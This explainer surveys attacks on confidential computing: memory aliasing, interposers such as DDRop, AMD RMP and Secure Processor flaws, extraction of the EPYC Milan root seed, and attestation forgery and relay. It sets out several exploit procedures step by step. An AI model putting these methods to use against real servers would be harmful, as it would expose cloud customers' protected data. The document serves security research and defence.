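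BadRAM does not always require physical access to the module, because some manufacturers leave the SPD chip unlocked and software with administrator rights can then rewrite it. In August 2026, researchers from Birmingham and Durham used this to build a complete attack on Windows 11, called Download More RAM. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports that a script creates the aliases, restarts the computer and switches off its antivirus software, with no further action by the user. The attack also extracted data from Windows' own enclaves, which rely on a hypervisor rather than on SGX. The researchers estimate that the affected product lines make up more than half of the high-performance consumer memory market. A server with the startup checks should still detect the false memory size, however the attacker changed it.

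### Battering RAM

A check at startup can only find aliases that exist at that point. In the slides for their May 2025 talk on *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) put a question mark next to Intel's check because they suspected that an attacker could change the memory between the check and the memory's later use.

Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham disclosed later that year, does this with a DDR4 memory interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. While the machine starts, the interposer passes all signals through unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases. The attacker later activates the interposer, which then changes some of the addresses sent to the memory module.

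On server SGX, the attack exposes an enclave's data in plaintext because SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key. The ciphertext therefore depends only on the data and the physical address, and the host decides which physical memory each enclave gets.

1. *Copy the ciphertext.* The victim enclave stores a secret at some physical address. The attacker switches on the alias and copies the ciphertext through another address in the protected region.
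2. *Reassign the memory.* The host takes the page away from the victim and gives it to a new enclave that the attacker controls.
3. *Put the ciphertext back.* The attacker uses the alias again to restore the old ciphertext.
4. *Read it.* The attacker's enclave reads the page. The key and the address are both correct, so the processor returns the victim's secret.

The copy in step 1 looks scrambled because the processor decrypts it with the tweak for the wrong address. But with AES-XTS, writing the scrambled data back through the same address reverses the decryption and produces the original ciphertext.

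The attacker can also reverse the procedure by having their own enclave write chosen data, copying the resulting ciphertext, and restoring it once the victim has the page. Intel accepts that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory and can reach attestation keys. Unlike WireTap, Battering RAM does not depend on guessing likely values, so it could also read a random encryption key or a private document.

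SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, so one virtual machine's ciphertext decrypts to nonsense in another. The researchers instead attacked the launch measurement, the hash that identifies a virtual machine's starting image. According to Keysight, they launched a legitimate virtual machine and captured its encrypted measurement. They then launched a backdoored virtual machine and overwrote its measurement with the captured one. The Secure Processor decrypted a valid hash and signed a report identifying the backdoored machine as the legitimate one.

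According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw. Running the startup check more often would not reliably fix it either, because the attacker could switch the aliases off during each check. Keysight notes that the attack does not directly apply to TDX or to machines with DDR5 memory. Current servers use DDR5, so for about a year the newest machines seemed safe from attackers who alter memory traffic.

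### Discarding writes on DDR5

That changed in September 2026, when *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that works on DDR5. DDR5 sends commands and addresses in a different format, which makes aliasing with an interposer impractical, so DDRop instead exploits the way DDR5 handles errors.

Each command that the processor sends to a DDR5 module can include a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s in the message even. For example, the processor would add a 1 to the command 1011, for a total of four 1s. If interference changes one bit on the way, the module counts an odd number of 1s. It then ignores the command and signals an error on a separate wire, so that the processor can respond.

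DDRop causes such an error during a write and blocks the error signal. The module discards the write, leaving the old ciphertext in the cell, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. If the discarded write would have lowered the customer's balance to 20, the program will later read the old ciphertext and decrypt it without error to 100.

The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. Of this, $45 pays for the interposer's circuit board, $40 for a microcontroller and the rest for a small controller board and electronic components. The attacker can install the interposer in minutes and then does everything else in software, using control of the operating system or hypervisor and the BIOS. The interposer also works at the memory's normal speed, whereas the TEE.fail researchers had to slow the memory down for their second-hand equipment, which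 made their attack easier to notice.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5. They also say it is the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, where earlier interposers could only read data.

### From a lost write to any physical address

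On TDX, the researchers used lost writes to take over a trust domain's page tables. The TDX module encrypts these tables with the trust domain's own key, and only the module may edit them, because otherwise the host could map one trust domain's memory into another.

The host still supplies the memory for the tables. When a trust domain needs another page table, the host picks a free page and asks the TDX module to add it. The page may hold data from an earlier use, so the module first fills it with empty entries, which point to no memory.

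1. *Prepare the page.* The attacker runs a trust domain of their own and leaves data in a page that, when decrypted with that trust domain's key, look like page-table entries. Each fake entry points to a physical address the attacker wants to reach.
2. *Request a page table.* The attacker's host offers this page to the TDX module as a new page table for the same trust domain.
3. *Discard the empty entries.* The module writes empty entries over the old data, and the interposer makes the memory drop those writes.
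4. *Use the fake entries.* The processor reads the page and decrypts it with the correct key. It finds entries that look as if the TDX module had written them, and follows them.

The attacker's trust domain can now use any physical address in the machine, including memory that holds other trust domains' data or the TDX module's records. The researchers report that this step works every time. The attack needs no bug in the victim's software because it targets a routine operation of the TDX module.

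However, access to an address does not give the attacker the key for the data there. The processor still uses the attacker's own trust domain key to encrypt everything that domain writes and decrypt everything it reads. The damage the attacker can do therefore depends on whose key protects the target and which of two integrity modes the machine uses.

### Logical and cryptographic integrity

In logical integrity, TDX's default mode, memory has an ownership bit much like the one in server SGX. *Intel TDX Security and Side Channels* explains that this bit tracks private memory. It separates trust domains from the host, but a single bit cannot record which trust domain wrote a line, so a write by the attacker's trust domain to a victim's memory passes the check.

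TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit tag that depends on the key. If the attacker's trust domain overwrites a victim's data, the tag does not match when the processor next reads the data with the victim's key. A random tag would match about once in 268 million attempts.

De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two attacks, and cryptographic integrity prevents only one of them.

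The first attack switches a victim into debug mode. TDX lets a host read a trust domain's memory if the customer has allowed debugging, which is recorded by a flag in the trust domain's control structure. The flag is off in real deployments. The control structure is encrypted with the victim's key, so the attacker cannot set the flag directly. But whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random-looking bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If attempts are independent, the chance is about 97% after five.

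Once debug mode is on, the host uses Intel's debugging interface to copy the victim's memory in plaintext. It then restores the original ciphertext of the control structure. The victim continues to run, and its later attestation reports show nothing unusual. This attack works only in logical integrity mode, because in cryptographic integrity mode the attacker's write would leave a tag that does not match the victim's key.

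The second attack forges a launch measurement. The attacker starts a trust domain with a backdoor and uses the fake page-table entries to reach the domain's control structure, which contains the measurement. The control structure uses the same key as the rest of the domain's memory, so the attacker can write to it in plaintext and replace the real measurement with that of a program a customer trusts. When a customer asks for an attestation, the TDX module reports the false measurement, and the machine signs it with its genuine key.

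Cryptographic integrity does not detect this, because the processor computes the correct tag for every write the attacker makes with the right key. It also does not prevent the attacker from getting the fake page table, because the leftover entries still have the tag from when the attacker's trust domain wrote them, and that tag is valid for the same key and address.

| What the attacker can do with DDRop on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
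|---|---|---|
| Reach any physical address from the attacker's own trust domain | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupt another trust domain's data unnoticed | Yes | No |
| Switch on a victim's debug mode and read its memory | Yes, 50% per attempt | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own trust domain | Yes | Yes |

Cryptographic integrity is still worth switching on because it protects against the debug attack on a trust domain that already holds a customer's secrets. It is less useful to a customer who has not sent any secrets yet, because a forged measurement could lead that customer to send them to the attacker. A dishonest data centre operator could wait for a new customer, or restart an existing customer's virtual machine and replace it with a backdoored one.

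### The narrower effect on SEV-SNP

DDRop also works on SEV-SNP and server SGX because neither can detect a missing write. Its effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The researchers describe interfering with protected virtual machines on both Intel's and AMD's platforms but claim to forge attestation only for TDX.

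The attack does not need a bug in the virtual machine on either platform, because it uses the operations a hypervisor uses to move protected memory. If the memory drops the writes during a move, the new location keeps its earlier contents. These old data help an attacker only if they change something important, such as a password check. Using a lost write to control a virtual machine would presumably take more work on AMD than on TDX, where a page table full of fake entries gives the attacker access to all of the memory.

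The AMD result is therefore weaker than those of BadRAM and Battering RAM, which both forged SEV-SNP's attestation. On a DDR5 machine with current firmware, the startup check protects AMD customers from BadRAM, and DDR5's command format protects them from Battering RAM.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What stays in the server | Strongest published result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | A module with a false size | Forged attestation and decrypted memory on SEV-SNP | AMD firmware that checks memory at startup |
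| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Less than €50 | An interposer | Plain reading and writing on server SGX, forged attestation on SEV-SNP | None in software or firmware |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | An interposer | Plain reading (default mode only) and forged attestation on TDX | No simple software patch; cryptographic integrity stops the debug attack |

The counter tree in client SGX would have detected the replayed data in all three attacks. With Battering RAM, the old ciphertext would no longer match its counter. With DDRop, the processor would have raised the tree's top counter, which is stored on the chip, for a write that never reached memory, so the next read would fail the check. An attacker could still crash the machine this way but could not make it accept the old data.

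## Flaws in the security processor and trusted firmware

DDRop needs a circuit board to make a server's memory lose a write, but a host can get the same effect with software alone if a component that the TEE has to trust is flawed. On AMD's servers, the trusted components include the Secure Processor's firmware, which launches confidential virtual machines and signs their attestations, and the microcode that enforces many of the memory rules. On Intel's, the TDX module does much of this. Customers can write constant-time code to protect against a side channel, but they can't work around a flaw in these components in their own code.

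### The table that protects itself

AMD's Reverse Map Table (RMP) stops the hypervisor from swapping a virtual machine's pages or writing to its memory directly. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) illustrates page swapping with a program that calls a function to check a password. The function returns 0 if the password is right, and an unrelated function on another page always returns 0. On SEV-ES, the hypervisor could swap the two pages in its page tables, so that the program called the unrelated function and accepted any password. Encryption did not prevent this, because the hypervisor never changed the data. On SEV-SNP, the processor refuses access to a swapped page because the page's mapping does not match the RMP. The RMP also records who owns each page, which lets the processor block direct writes by the hypervisor.

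The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, so it takes up 16 GB on a server with 4 TB of memory. That is far too much to keep on the chip, so AMD stores the table in ordinary memory. The table therefore includes entries for its own pages, which prevent the hypervisor from writing to those pages. The hypervisor can still request changes, either through a special instruction whose microcode rejects dangerous requests or through the Secure Processor.

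The table holds the entries for its own pages, so one wrong entry can let an attacker write to the whole table. Each page of the table holds 256 entries. Suppose the table starts at page 1,000 of the machine's memory (a made-up number that ignores a short header). Page 1,003 then holds the entries for pages 768 to 1,023, including its own. An attacker who changes that single entry can write to page 1,003, and from there unlock all the table's pages up to 1,023. One of these is page 1,004, which holds the entries for the next 256 pages, so the attacker can continue in the same way to the end of the table.

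The attacker's most valuable target is the context page, which the Secure Processor keeps for each confidential virtual machine. The page holds the machine's launch measurement and a setting that allows or forbids debugging. The Secure Processor encrypts the page, but nothing checks whether the ciphertext has changed, and only the RMP prevents the hypervisor from overwriting the page.

### RMPocalypse: one write during initialisation

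When a server switches on SEV-SNP, the hypervisor sets aside memory for the table and asks the Secure Processor to fill it in. The table cannot protect this memory until that is done, so something else has to keep the hypervisor out. AMD's source code describes two barriers, one at the memory controller and one that stops the main cores from writing to this memory at all.

Schlüter and Shinde had one core write to the table repeatedly during initialisation, and found their value in the table afterwards. They first suspected that the Secure Processor was ignoring data in the cores' caches, but a test on a Zen 3 processor made this unlikely. They then repeated the attack with writes that bypassed the cache, and these failed, so the barrier at the memory controller was working. They concluded by elimination that the barrier at the cores was not active.

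An attacker can therefore leave a false entry in a core's cache while the Secure Processor is filling in the RMP. The memory controller keeps the entry out of memory until the Secure Processor finishes and removes that barrier. The attacker then flushes the cache, and the false entry overwrites the correct one. The RMP's rules are in force by then, but they don't stop the overwrite because the processor applies them when a core makes a write, and this write is already in the cache.

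The researchers confirmed the flaw on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. They used it to forge attestations, switch on debugging, insert code into a virtual machine and restore old register contents. The Hacker News (2025) reports a 100% success rate. AMD learned of the flaw in February 2025 and disclosed it in October, with a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. According to the server maker MiTAC Computing, AMD reproduced the attack, attributed it to a race condition (a flaw that depends on the order of events) and released fixes.

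### Fabricked: the table that nobody wrote

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) gained control of the same table by preventing the Secure Processor from writing it.

An AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by a network, the Infinity Fabric. Part of this network, the Data Fabric, uses routing rules to send each memory request either to DRAM or to a device such as a USB controller. At startup, the Secure Processor sets the rules for DRAM. The motherboard's boot firmware (UEFI) sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows what is attached. AMD does not sign this firmware, and SEV-SNP's threat model treats it as potentially malicious. Yet the firmware is responsible for asking the Secure Processor to lock the rules once they are complete.

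1. *Leave the rules unlocked.* The researchers removed the locking request from their motherboard's firmware. The server still started, and the Secure Processor later agreed to switch on SEV-SNP without checking the lock.
2. *Add a false rule.* Just before initialisation, the host adds a device rule that covers the RMP's addresses and leads to a place where no device answers.
3. *Lose the writes.* The Secure Processor writes the initial table, and the Data Fabric discards every write. The Secure Processor still reports success. The memory keeps whatever the host had put there.
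4. *Remove the rule.* The host restores the normal routing, and the server runs with a table that the host controls.

The third step depends on a second flaw, which appears when a device rule and a DRAM rule cover the same address. The main cores' requests for DRAM ignore the device rule. The researchers checked this by storing a value, adding a device rule over its address and reading the same value back. But the Secure Processor's requests follow the device rule first. Comments in AMD's code suggest that these requests should go to DRAM, and the researchers could not tell whether the hardware or the comments were wrong.

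With control of the RMP, they overwrote the encrypted debug setting on a virtual machine's context page. As in DDRop's attack on TDX, each attempt had a 50% chance of switching debugging on. In 1,006 experiments, success took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The host can switch debugging on after the customer has received a report that it is off, and then read and write all the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine cannot detect failed attempts.

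The researchers also forged attestations, as in Battering RAM, by copying a legitimate virtual machine's encrypted measurement over that of a modified one, and every attempt succeeded.

The flaw presumably affected Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors as well as Zen 5, because AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which cover all three generations. However, the bulletin's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", and Schlüter and colleagues ran the attack only on a Zen 5 processor because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD released the fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the bulletin in April 2026. A customer can check for the fix in the attestation report.

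AMD describes the flaw as a failure to check the lock. The researchers recommend that the Secure Processor check or set the lock itself, then make sure that no device rule overlaps its important data. That would stop the attack even if the Secure Processor's requests still follow device rules first. Changing that order might require a new generation of processors.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that moves the addresses of the processor's internal devices, such as the power management unit. This also reroutes the Secure Processor's memory accesses, which let the researchers make it write attacker-controlled values. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed another missing lock, on registers that control internal input and output. A host's administrator might be able to use this flaw to run code on the Secure Processor.

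### Forged microcode

A host that could replace the microcode would control the instruction that changes the RMP. AMD's processors are therefore supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed. EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers found in the signature check, allowed anyone with administrator rights to load their own microcode.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw in September 2024 and AMD fixed it in December. The two companies waited until 3 February 2025 to disclose it so that AMD's customers could install the update. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reported that AMD later added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors.

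The faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, so AMD could not simply replace it and instead issued new microcode that helps prevent an attacker from loading a malicious version afterwards. Some platforms also needed new firmware for the Secure Processor so that the attestation report shows whether the fix is active. Customers have to check the report, since a malicious host has an incentive not to install the update.

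### The root secret of EPYC Milan

To trust these repairs, a customer has to believe the firmware version in the attestation report. AMD makes the version hard to fake by deriving a different attestation key, the VCEK, for each version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, by Shen and Qin (2026), explains the method and shows how to defeat it on Milan, the Zen 3 generation of EPYC.

Each chip has a secret number, the root seed, in its fuses. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255. At startup, a program in read-only memory hashes the root seed 255 − *v* times for version *v*, and gives the firmware only a value derived from the result. Version 5 therefore gets a seed hashed 250 times, and version 6 a seed hashed 249 times. Anyone with version 6's seed can hash it once more to get version 5's, but nobody knows a practical way to go from 5 to 6. An attacker who takes over old firmware should therefore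 get only old keys. (The real scheme repeats this for three layers: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode.)

Shen and Qin first needed to run their own code on the Secure Processor. Their method, MilanLaunchy, works because Milan checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but not on the decrypted result. An attacker can't change the encrypted firmware but can change the key that decrypts it. A wrong key normally produces garbage, but after about 2³² tries, which take a few minutes, the attacker finds one that turns the first four bytes into an instruction to jump to the attacker's code.

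AMD had known about the underlying flaw since 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number, but Milan's read-only memory still accepts the old firmware. MilanLaunchy therefore still works, although by itself it yields only the lowest version's keys, which a careful verifier rejects.

The second attack, BadFuse, extracts the root seed. The hardware stops the firmware from reading the seed's fuses after startup, but not from programming them. Programming a fuse changes a 0 to a 1 permanently, and has no effect on a bit that is already 1. The attacker programs one fuse, restarts the machine and sees whether the attestation key has changed. With a seed of only four bits, 1010, this would give:

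| Fuse programmed | Seed before | Seed after | Attestation key | Original bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1010 | 1010 | Unchanged | 1 |
| Second | 1010 | 1110 | Changed | 0 |
| Third | 1110 | 1110 | Unchanged | 1 |
| Fourth | 1110 | 1111 | Changed | 0 |

The real seed has 256 bits, so the attack takes 256 restarts. At the end, all the chip's seed fuses are 1, but the attacker knows the original seed and can compute the original keys on any computer. AMD had designed error-detecting codes that could have exposed the changes, but Shen and Qin found that they were switched off.

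They also describe a faster method that leaves the seed intact. Milan has fuses for the hash of a custom public key, which takes precedence over AMD's when the processor checks firmware. An attacker can program the hash of their own key into these fuses and sign firmware marked as version 255. For this version, the processor hashes the root seed 255 − 255 = 0 times, so the attacker gets the equivalent of the root seed.

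Someone with the root seed can compute the key for any version, and AMD's certificates cover these keys because they are the chip's correct keys. The host can therefore run old, vulnerable firmware and sign a report with the newest version's key. The report passes the customer's minimum-version check, so a Milan customer can no longer be sure that the host has installed the fixes for RMPocalypse, Fabricked or the microcode flaw.

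Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues needed physical access and voltage glitches to extract the same secret in 2021. Shen and Qin did it entirely in software, using the server's built-in management controller to rewrite the flash chip. An intruder who took over such a controller could presumably do this remotely.

AMD's response is not convincing. *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (AMD, 2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which exploits a known flaw. But the 2021 mitigation left that flaw in place and only limited the attacker to old keys, and BadFuse removes this limit.

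MilanLaunchy does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5, where the processor also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan. It is not known whether an attacker who got code onto a newer Secure Processor in some other way could program its fuses.

### Google's assessment of TDX

Intel can replace the whole TDX module with an update, but the module is growing. Version 1.5 has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, mainly for live migration and for running virtual machines inside a trust domain. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel in mid-2025.

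Live migration moves a running trust domain to another server, for instance so the operator can repair the first one. The host transports the data but must not be able to read or change it. A small "migration" trust domain on each server checks the other server against a policy, and the two exchange encryption keys. The first server's TDX module then encrypts the trust domain's memory and settings, and the second server's module builds a new trust domain from them. Some steps take so long that the host may interrupt them to do other work. When the host resumes an import, the module must make sure no conflicting operation took place in the meantime.

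Google's five-person team had the module's source code and reviewed the functions that hosts and trust domains can call, especially those added since version 1.0. Automated searches of the code for common mistakes found little. The team also used Google's Gemini to look for flaws. Unlike in an earlier Google review, the team had a machine that could run TDX. They wrote a toolkit to test unusual cases on it and build working attacks.

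Researchers found five vulnerabilities in Intel TDX. The most serious, CVE-2025-30513, let a malicious host turn a protected trust domain into a debuggable one and take it over completely, using only software. DDRop uses an interposer to do this. The other four vulnerabilities let a malicious host or trust domain read the TDX module's confidential memory.

Intel fixed all five in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the platform. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its customers. However, Intel's default setting gives verifiers a year before they reject machines with the TDX flaws disclosed that month.

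Google had already reviewed version 1.0, and Microsoft had reviewed version 1.5, both with Intel's help. Each review found several vulnerabilities, and the third still found a way to take over a trust domain completely, so serious flaws probably remain. That team could not examine MCHECK, the code that checks whether the boot firmware has configured the machine correctly, because its source was not available. A missing check of this kind made Fabricked possible on AMD. Schlüter and colleagues could not test Intel's processors for a similar flaw because Intel does not document how they route memory requests. In an earlier review, Google's reviewers had considered malicious boot firmware on TDX without finding a weakness, but they also complained about missing specifications and source code.

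### Updates and new silicon

| Flaw | Affected processors | Repair | What an update cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | EPYC, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Firmware, announced October 2025 | No remaining hardware flaw reported |
| Fabricked | EPYC Zen 5, with fixes also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware, November and December 2025 | Possibly the order of the routing rules |
| Microcode signature flaw | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode and firmware, from December 2024 | The faulty check in read-only memory |
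| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | EPYC Zen 3 | None for the combined attack | Read-only memory and any seed already extracted |
| Five TDX vulnerabilities | Xeons running earlier versions of the TDX module | New TDX module | No remaining hardware flaw reported |

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that fall outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides updates for an attack on the Secure Processor that requires physical access, which AMD considers out of scope. BadFuse needs only software, so it is within scope, yet AMD declined to act on it. This may be because firmware could fix the first flaw but could do little about BadFuse.

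To prevent BadFuse, Shen and Qin recommend protecting the fuses in hardware against later programming and making the processor reject custom root keys. AMD could build both protections into future chips. On a Milan processor, new firmware cannot make a leaked seed secret again, and an attacker can load the old firmware to extract a seed that has not leaked. A customer who distrusts the host would therefore have to reject Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report.

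## Forged and borrowed attestations

An attacker with the root seed of a Milan processor can sign reports that pass every check a customer makes. But attackers can also deceive a customer without stealing a key, and a fix for one kind of deception often doesn't prevent another. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an analysis program in a confidential virtual machine. It asks for an attestation and sends the records if the attestation passes its checks. An attacker can still get the records in three ways.

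An accurate attestation may come from a compromised machine. The right program runs in a real TEE, and the hospital's check passes because the measurement is as expected, the firmware is current and the signature is valid. But the operator has attached an interposer to the memory bus, or knows of a flaw that the vendor has not patched, and obtains the records once they arrive. The attestation covers the code and firmware that the processor loaded, but not the hardware plugged into the memory slots.

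An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge the whole attestation. The hospital again sees the right measurement, current firmware and a valid signature, but the attacker made up the measurement and the firmware version. The check passes because the key produces valid signatures whether it is inside a processor or in a file on the attacker's laptop. The hospital then sends the records to an ordinary program whose memory the attacker can read.

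In a relay attack, the attestation is genuine but belongs to another machine. The attacker forwards the hospital's random number to a real TEE that runs the right program, and sends its report back. The report is accurate and fresh, so the check passes. The hospital wrongly assumes that the machine in the report is the one at the other end of the connection.

Battering RAM, Fabricked and DDRop make the machine's own hardware sign a false measurement, so the attacker can forge an attestation without stealing a key. The hospital can't distinguish it from one forged with a stolen key. But the attacker needs control of a real TEE machine for every such forgery, whereas an attacker with a stolen key can forge attestations on any computer.

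### What one stolen PCK can sign

On an uncompromised Intel machine, the quoting enclave creates an attestation key, and a second enclave signs it with the PCK. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* that the second enclave first checks, inside the machine, that the request comes from the real quoting enclave. A remote customer cannot see this check and has to infer it from the signature.

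The TEE.fail researchers extracted a PCK by watching the memory bus, which let them skip that verification:

1. *Make an attestation key.* The attacker generates an ordinary key pair on any computer.
2. *Vouch for it.* The attacker writes the statement that a real quoting enclave would have made about its key, and signs it with the stolen PCK.
3. *Write the quote.* A quote is Intel's name for a signed attestation. The attacker fills in the measurement the customer expects, a current firmware version, the customer's random number and a public key of the attacker's own, then signs with the key from step 1.
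4. *Attach the certificate.* Intel's certificate for the PCK is genuine, so the attacker only has to include it.

The hospital follows the chain from Intel's root key through the PCK's certificate and the attestation key to the quote. Every signature is valid, and Intel's records give the processor "UpToDate" status. The hospital therefore encrypts its records with the attacker's public key.

The measurement is only a number in the quote, so the attacker can impersonate any SGX or TDX program whose expected measurement they know. Chuang and colleagues point out that the attacker can do this on any processor, including one with no TEE.

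But the PCK's certificate also identifies the processor the key belongs to. The attacker cannot change this identifier without invalidating Intel's signature, so all quotes forged with one PCK appear to come from the same processor. Several of the proposed defences depend on this.

### BuilderNet, dstack and Secret

Cloud customers usually know which company runs their machines. Many blockchain services instead let anyone add a computer to the network if it presents a valid attestation. The operator may be anonymous and have physical access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues chose three such uses of TEEs to show what a bus attack can achieve.

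BuilderNet's members assemble users' pending transactions into blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, and the service handles millions of dollars in value each month. TDX is supposed to keep the operator of each machine from seeing the transactions. An operator with forged attestations could extract the service's configuration secrets and front-run users without the other participants noticing. Front-running means seeing a trade before it happens and placing an order ahead of it to profit from the price change.

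Phala Network's dstack is a software kit for running ordinary packaged applications inside TDX with few changes. These applications rely on TDX attestation, so the stolen PCK broke the guarantees of all of them. The researchers demonstrated this by running a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection, while both still passed attestation.

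The researchers got the Secret blockchain's master key by attacking an enclave directly, a case of a compromised machine. They could also have used the PCK to forge an attestation and present a fake enclave to the network. Secret's currency had a market value of about $57 million.

### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

The dstack demonstrations also involved Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which protects data on a graphics processor (GPU). A customer of such a service receives two attestations, one for the CVM and one for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CVM's attestation and took the GPU's from a different computer. The customer saw a valid Nvidia signature for a real, protected GPU. But that attestation did not tie the GPU to a particular CVM, so the customer could not tell that the GPU was in another computer and was not running the workload.

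The attack on the GPU attestation was therefore a relay and did not require breaking Nvidia's hardware or stealing an Nvidia key. Chuang and colleagues' 2026 list of remedies included no new binding from Nvidia. Intel and AMD offer ways to show who owns or operates a machine, but these identify the CPU's platform and do not link a GPU to a CVM.

Such a link would stop an attacker from borrowing the attestation of somebody else's GPU. Because it relies on the CPU attestation, it might not stop an attacker who connects their own suitable GPU to an unprotected virtual machine. If the GPU's report identified that virtual machine, the attacker could use a stolen PCK to forge a matching TDX quote.

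### Attested TLS

A relay works only if the customer cannot tell which machine is at the other end of the connection. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation and puts a value from the connection into the report's free field to tie the attestation to that connection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven choices for this value in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, a paper accepted at the European security conference ESORICS. They modelled the protocols in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. This formal analysis of the designs does not show that anyone intercepted real users' data.

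A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a shared secret. From this secret they derive temporary keys for the rest of the handshake, and then the keys that encrypt the actual data. The hospital needs to know that the TEE in the attestation holds these data keys, and that nobody else does. The August 2026 version of a working document by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, lists how far each binding gets:

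| Value in the attestation | Strongest link to the connection |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS message | None |
| Separate random number for the attestation | None |
| Server's public key | None |
| Attestation number and server's public key | None |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's first message) | Shared secret |
| Attestation number and early exporter | Shared secret |
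| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | Shared secret |
| The researchers' own proposal | Handshake keys |

None of the seven binds the attestation to the data keys, and all are vulnerable to relay attacks. The researchers doubt that any attestation sent during the handshake can be bound to the data keys without further assumptions.

The attacks differ greatly in difficulty, however. If the attestation contains only the client's random number, the attacker can forward the number to a genuine TEE and return the report without stealing anything. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, because the server must sign part of the handshake with it. Sardar and colleagues say this binding fails if the private key leaks through a bug or if someone outside the TEE has access to it, for instance because they supplied it.

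Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform and one of the affected products, combined a random number with the server's public key. In their response, *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina concede that an attacker with the private key passes every check. The random number is right, the public key matches, the hardware's signature is valid, and the measurements fit the customer's policy. But they stress that the attacker first has to get the key out of the TEE, and that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves.

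Cocos AI's reply is reasonable but limited. TEE.fail extracted a signing key from OpenSSL in a confidential virtual machine, so such keys can leak. But Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, and an attacker would presumably have to extract it before the handshake times out. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and gives the exploitation status as "none".

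Sardar and colleagues argue that a key can leak without any physical attack. They cite a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A program that relied on these numbers might generate a guessable key. They do not claim that this happened in any attested TLS product.

They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because their flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity while Fabricked scored 5.9. This comparison is weak evidence because TEE.fail and WireTap have no score, since the vendors exclude physical attacks, and attacks that need administrator rights get lower scores, as StackWarp did.

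SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. Meta originally used only the client's TLS random number. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, the security company Trail of Bits audited the system without finding the relay attack. Meta's updated specification also includes the server's public key, which should make a relay much harder. Sardar and colleagues still classed it as vulnerable in September 2026, along with Edgeless Systems' product Contrast. The Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation special-interest group had archived its own implementation in July.

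The researchers recommend attestation after the handshake, when the data keys exist and the attestation can refer to them. They believe this can tie the attestation to the connection. With this approach, the connection opens before the client knows whether to trust the server, so the client must withhold its secrets until the attestation arrives. Privasys, another affected developer, switched to attestation after the handshake in September 2026.

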